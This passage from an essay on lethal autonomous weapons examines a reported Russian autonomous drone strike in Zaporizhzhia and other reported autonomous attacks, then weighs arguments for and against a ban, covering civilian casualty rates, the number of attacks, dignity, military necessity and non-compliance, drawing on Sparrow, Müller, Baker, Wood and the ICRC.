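Ukraine is a party to the war, but outside evidence supports some of its account. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

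Sparrow was not convinced that the drone was fully autonomous. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he pointed out that people had chosen the petrol station and the type of target. He compared the drone with the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that, like the Harop, hunts for air-defence radars. On the usual definition, though, the drone probably counts as autonomous for the same reason the Harop does.

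Poor target recognition does not seem to have caused the deaths. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near a city petrol station and never reached its target. Moffett writes that the three victims were running for shelter. If the navigation had worked, the drone would have flown into propane tanks at the station, which might have been worse.

The strike therefore counts against its planners at least as much as against the software. A propane tank is a more specific target than anything an artillery crew could choose, but this did not protect anyone because the planners had sent the drone to a place that civilians use. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Arkin's six reasons concern mistakes and crimes by soldiers in the field, and mostly don't apply when commanders choose the wrong kind of target. An ethical governor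 might have blocked the attack, but only if the Russian forces had wanted a rule against it.

### Other autonomous attacks

Ukraine appears to have been the first to kill people with autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed a test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. A later article, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and still treats it as unconfirmed. Unlike Arkin's robot, which waits when it is unsure, drones with these instructions could spare civilians only if there were none in the area.

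Reports of autonomy have since become more common on both sides. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets, in October 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. In the same year Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, described three Ukrainian drones that jointly determined when to strike a Russian position. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, a 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, says Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones in June 2026 against targets on the supply routes to Crimea. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, and by late August nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks.

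Baker has said that the first killings by autonomous weapons took place in Yemen. He may have had in mind the UN report that people usually cite for the first such killings, which is about Libya. In that 2021 report, the UN's panel of experts on Libya described attacks on retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. According to the Straits Times article, the panel found that a drone had attacked without any human decision. The panel wrote only that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and it did not establish that anyone had died in such an attack.

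### Counting attacks

None of these cases gives a rate of civilian harm. *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 37 Percent* (Osmanqizi, 2026) reports that UN monitors documented 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured in Ukraine in the first half of 2026. Three deaths in the following week is a small number by comparison, but autonomous drones may also have made up a tiny share of the attacks. Ukraine says Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, and there is no public count of how many flew.

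Suppose that 50 autonomous drones killed three civilians while 1,000 piloted drones killed 30. The autonomous drones would have killed fewer people in total but twice as many per flight. If 500 autonomous drones had killed those three civilians, they would have killed a fifth as many per flight as the piloted drones. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia and the absence of reported deaths in Crimea are consistent with either a higher or a lower rate per flight. Flights that harm nobody rarely make the news, and investigators can identify an autonomous drone only if enough of it survives.

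The piloted drones would also have to carry similar warheads and attack similar targets in places with as many civilians. Otherwise an autonomous drone could look safe because its users sent it to an empty trench, or dangerous because they sent it to a petrol station.

Jamming makes it harder to find a fair comparison for autonomous drones. Armed forces want them partly because they keep working where jamming would cut a piloted drone off from its operator. There, the alternative may be a missile with a much larger warhead, in which case an autonomous drone could save civilians even if it often missed. Or there may be no practical alternative, and the attack would not happen without the autonomous drone.

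## Whether fewer civilian deaths would make a ban wrong

Even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians in each attack than the soldiers and weapons they replaced, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths only if that reduction carried over to the whole war and nothing else that remained legal could achieve it. Baker does not conclude in his 2018 essays that a ban would lead to more deaths, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from his suggestion about more specific targeting. Someone could also accept that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths and still think it right.

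### The standard for a machine

Sparrow denies that doing better than human soldiers is the right test. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, he argues, the fact that other soldiers typically kill three does not justify it. Any soldier can refrain from such killings, so we can reasonably expect perfect compliance even though soldiers seldom achieve it. In his view, people can defend deploying a machine that will foreseeably break the rules of distinction and proportionality only if they think the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

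Even with perfect compliance, civilians could die in lawful attacks or through careful soldiers' honest mistakes. Sparrow's example therefore counts against a machine only if its errors are more like negligence than honest mistakes. He could say that they are, because the commander knew beforehand that the machine would make some. But a commander who puts frightened 19-year-olds on a checkpoint also knows that some of them will probably shoot the wrong person. Although we can demand that the 19-year-olds never do this and can't demand anything of a machine, a government choosing between them can still predict the errors each will make.

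Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) offers material for a reply, although it does not discuss Sparrow's example. Müller argues that we can tolerate a weapon that occasionally kills without anyone being responsible, because we already accept some deaths in other areas as long as people take due care. Regulators license medicines knowing that some patients will suffer serious side effects. Engineers build bridges to withstand likely floods, and if a river that has stayed below five metres for 200 years rises to eight and destroys a bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame. Müller then judges autonomous weapons by their overall consequences. On that basis, a government that expects 100 civilian deaths under one policy and 60 under another should choose the second.

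Unlike civilians under attack, patients usually agree to take a medicine and hope to benefit from it. Sparrow considers a claim that civilians sometimes consent too, since people in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive ground operations. He replies that this consent is coerced, because the attacker only lets them choose how to be endangered. He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack. But if the attack will happen anyway, their preference is a good reason to use the less dangerous weapon.

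Sparrow and Müller are partly answering different questions. Sparrow asks what would make it ethical to use a weapon, and Müller asks which weapons governments should allow, given that there will be wars. Someone can consistently hold that two wrongful deaths are inexcusable and that a policy leading to two is better than one leading to three. They still disagree about whether a government may adopt a weapon it expects to kill some people wrongfully if the alternative would kill more.

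Existing law contains both kinds of standard. It forbids attacks on civilians, even by an army that carries out fewer of them than other armies do, but it also requires attackers to choose their weapons to minimise incidental harm to civilians as far as feasible. The ICRC says this duty may sometimes require an army to choose an autonomous weapon that its user can quickly switch off over one that can't be. By the same reasoning, the duty could be a reason to choose an autonomous weapon over an artillery shell. So Sparrow's example shows that a machine is not acceptable merely because it does better than soldiers, but any additional deaths that a ban would lead to still count against the ban.

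### More attacks

If totals matter, the number of attacks matters as well as the harm in each. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | Attacks | Civilian deaths per attack | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Autonomous weapons, same number of attacks | 1,000 | 0.06 | 60 |
| Autonomous weapons, twice as many attacks | 2,000 | 0.06 | 120 |

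The autonomous weapons kill 40% fewer civilians per attack, but they kill more in total if they are cheap enough to double the number of attacks. Total deaths break even at about 1,667 attacks (100 ÷ 0.06), or 1.67 times the original number. In general, the break-even number of attacks is the original number multiplied by the old death rate divided by the new one. A weapon that halved the death rate would break even at twice as many attacks, and one that cut it by 90% would break even at ten times as many.

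This assumes that the extra attacks are as safe as the others. They might be more dangerous to civilians, because commanders might attack targets they used to leave alone when civilians lived nearby. If the extra attacks killed 0.12 civilians each on average, about 333 of these attacks would cancel out the 40 lives saved. But extra attacks could also save civilians if they destroyed guns shelling a city or ended the war sooner. The number of attacks matters less for some weapons. A ship's defensive gun fires only when something is coming towards the ship, so making the gun cheaper would not give it more missiles to shoot down.

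Autonomous weapons might also lead to more wars. Sparrow thinks robotic weapons lower the threshold for conflict because governments can use force without their own troops being killed. He notes that the same is true of remotely controlled drones, so the objection is not specific to autonomy. Müller says the problem applies to any weapon that lets one side fight from a distance, and mentions that a Church council banned archery against fellow Christians in 1139. He expects the risk of war to fall again once the other side has the same weapon, and sees little difference so far between autonomous and remotely controlled weapons.

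These replies are not very reassuring. Insurgents may never catch up, and if two rival states both have robots, each would lose fewer soldiers in a war. Sparrow also points out that remotely controlled long-range drones send so much data by satellite and radio that an army can fly only a limited number at once, and that autonomous weapons would let it field more. Müller himself writes that if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain, the consequences "would certainly be bad". The computers in the Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each, so killer robots may already be getting cheap and easy to obtain. The ICRC also warns that a conflict could escalate because nobody has the time or the means to switch a weapon off.

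The example supports a limit on the number of attacks at least as well as it supports a ban. If states could hold attacks at 1,000, they would keep the whole benefit. The ICRC proposes limits on the scale of use, including on how many targets a weapon can engage, but a limit on targets per weapon would make little difference if an army launched thousands of drones that each attacked once.

### Dignity

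People can object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity without disputing any of these figures. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends emphasising the claim that only humans should make decisions about life and death, partly because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes". This does not show that the claim is correct.

In his essay for The Strategy Bridge, Baker grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill. If a weapon with both autonomous and remote-controlled modes killed someone, only people who knew which mode it was in would know whether it had violated that person's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, just as a peeping Tom violates someone's privacy even if nobody catches him. But he calls invisible violations an "uncomfortably ethereal" basis for regulating something as crude as violence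 in war. The laws and ethics of war, he writes, focus almost exclusively on reducing physical harm and suffering, and states are more likely to obey rules that reflect how wars are really fought. He adds that China's submissions to the UN expert group included essentially all the objections on the ICRC's list except the one about dignity.

The point about invisibility is weaker than it appears. The law treats murder and honest mistakes very differently, even though outsiders often cannot tell whether a soldier who shot a civilian knew the victim was a civilian. Investigators might also be able to recover the mode from the weapon's records. Müller expects such records to make war crimes easier to prove, although the army that owned the weapon would usually control the records.

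Baker also says nobody seems to have explained convincingly how the violation of dignity is supposed to work. Sparrow had offered an explanation two years earlier, based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, which means an attack has to express an attitude towards him and not just towards the situation. Sparrow argues that if a robot decides whom to kill, nobody has taken any attitude towards the victim. But he admits that this depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If it is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it, much as when an officer fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there.

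Sparrow falls back on the claim that some ways of killing express contempt because people widely understand them that way. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and says that exposing people to death by robot treats them like vermin. He compares this to mutilating corpses, which is a war crime even though the dead cannot suffer. This is a good counterexample to the idea that only physical harm matters in war, though Baker did qualify that idea with "almost exclusively". Soldiers can also mutilate a body without anyone finding out, and people don't usually consider this a problem for the rule.

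However, Sparrow's argument concerns respect for the enemy, while the table concerns civilian lives. If the number of attacks stayed at 1,000, a ban would avoid disrespecting enemy soldiers but lead to 40 more civilian deaths. Someone could accept this if they think respect limits what we may do even to save lives, as many people think about torture. The deaths are harder to accept when the disrespect depends on public attitudes, which might change if robots were plainly saving civilians. Sparrow concedes that this dependence makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

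The ICRC's 2018 report extends the concern about dignity to civilians put at risk by attacks on lawful targets. It also appeals to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. According to the report, moral revulsion helped bring about the treaties against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. States have evidently acted on such feelings, which counts against Baker's realism. But mines had already maimed many people, and the lasers were designed to cause permanent blindness, so the treaties fit his view that the laws of war are mainly about physical harm.

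### Whether the machine needs to kill

Arkin expects robots to spare civilians partly because they need not protect themselves, but this can also support a ban on lethal robots. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood grants Arkin's claims about aim, speed and caution, and asks why such capable machines would have to kill anyone. Armies win by putting enemy soldiers out of action, which they can also do by wounding or capturing them. Soldiers who get close enough to an armed enemy to aim for his leg may be killed, but a robot can take that risk. Wood argues that if a robot could stop the enemy just as well without trying to kill him, killing him would be unnecessary and therefore wrong.

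The legal version of this argument relies on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". It also requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Wood concludes that a state would first have to show that making an autonomous weapon lethal brought a real military advantage. The state would also have to show why the machine could not ask a human before killing.

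Wood acknowledges that his objection from necessity would fail if lethal machines fought better than non-lethal ones, and in many cases they probably would. A soldier with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle or call in artillery, and leg wounds can be fatal without prompt treatment. An explosive missile also can't be aimed to wound rather than kill. Wood suggests that a machine armed with missiles could request a human's permission to kill, and that the human could give blanket permission to use whatever force the machine determined to be appropriate. But giving that permission is hardly different from launching a lethal autonomous weapon.

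His argument is more persuasive about the alternatives a ban would still allow. If robots save civilians because they can be more cautious than soldiers, then robots that disarm people, or that wait for a human decision before killing, could save many of the same civilians. Wood, who opposes a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, quotes John Canning's description of a "dream machine" that would take a soldier's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. If anyone could build something like it, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would lead to fewer deaths than Arkin's comparison with soldiers suggests. This matters less for Baker's argument, because a torpedo cannot disarm a submarine's crew.

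### What an anti-personnel ban would cost

Baker's clearest examples are weapons that attack submarines and radars, and an anti-personnel ban would leave both legal. On his premises, such a ban would therefore do almost no harm where his case is most convincing. It could lead to more civilian deaths elsewhere. For example, enemy soldiers might dig in around a farmhouse with a family inside, and jamming might rule out a piloted drone. An autonomous weapon that struck the soldiers individually might spare the family, while an army without one might shell the whole position.

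The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. States also disagree about what a white flag means. France, Belgium and some other states treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it only as a request to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected from attack if he wants them for personal gain, but not while he is stealing them to help the enemy.

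People also make mistakes in such cases, and we are assuming that machines would kill fewer civilians. But a machine could be better than infantry at sparing civilians and worse at taking prisoners. The lives of soldiers trying to surrender would then be a reason for an anti-personnel ban, even if some civilians died as a result of it.

Weapons bans have treated people and objects differently before. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and the treaty against blinding lasers did not stop armed forces from developing lasers to use against equipment. The ICRC adds that armed forces already use autonomous weapons mainly against objects, so they would have little to give up, although recent drone attacks have made this less true.

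An anti-personnel ban would also not cover many attacks that kill civilians. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for an object such as a propane tank. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that this would not be enough. The ICRC also wants other restrictions, including a ban on using autonomous weapons where civilians or civilian objects are present.

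This last rule would be harder for Baker to accept than the anti-personnel ban. More specific targeting can spare civilians only if there are some near the target, so the rule would forbid autonomous weapons in the places where they could save civilian lives. The ICRC defends the rule by arguing that conditions change quickly around civilians and that users cannot reliably judge beforehand whether every possible strike will be lawful. If the ICRC is right, there is also reason to doubt that the weapons would harm fewer civilians per attack in such places.

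### Governments that ignore a ban

Baker also reports an argument that malign actors would ignore a ban, leaving only law-abiding states without the weapons. Paulo Santos made a similar argument in a 2015 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*. Santos, a pacifist, had signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but he doubted that one would work. Nuclear weapons require materials that are easy to track, whereas a robotics laboratory could take a few weeks to build a crude machine that fired at anything that moved. He thought a ban would drive this work underground and preferred strict regulation. But laboratories could also hide this work from regulators.

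A ban can do a lot of good even if some states ignore it. Müller opposes a ban on killer robots but cites the bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines as evidence that states could stop developing such robots. The ICRC says there have been far fewer mine victims since the 1997 treaty, although military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential enemies do. It thinks bans work best when states adopt them before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as they did with blinding lasers. It is too late to do that for autonomous weapons as a whole, since the ICRC (2026) says that whether anyone will use them is no longer the question.

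States that obeyed an anti-personnel ban could still defend themselves by using autonomous guns to shoot down violators' drones. But violations would be hard to detect. A drone that hunts tanks might need only new software to hunt people, and an inspector who examined it before the change would find nothing illegal. Baker's point about switchable modes weakens the case for a ban more than it weakened the dignity objection, because states are less likely to keep to a treaty if they cannot tell whether their rivals are complying.

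The argument about malign actors does not by itself show that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. A government that ignored the ban would probably not be using its weapons to spare civilians. Civilians would be worse off if law-abiding states used cruder weapons instead, or if they lost ground to an enemy who treated civilians badly.
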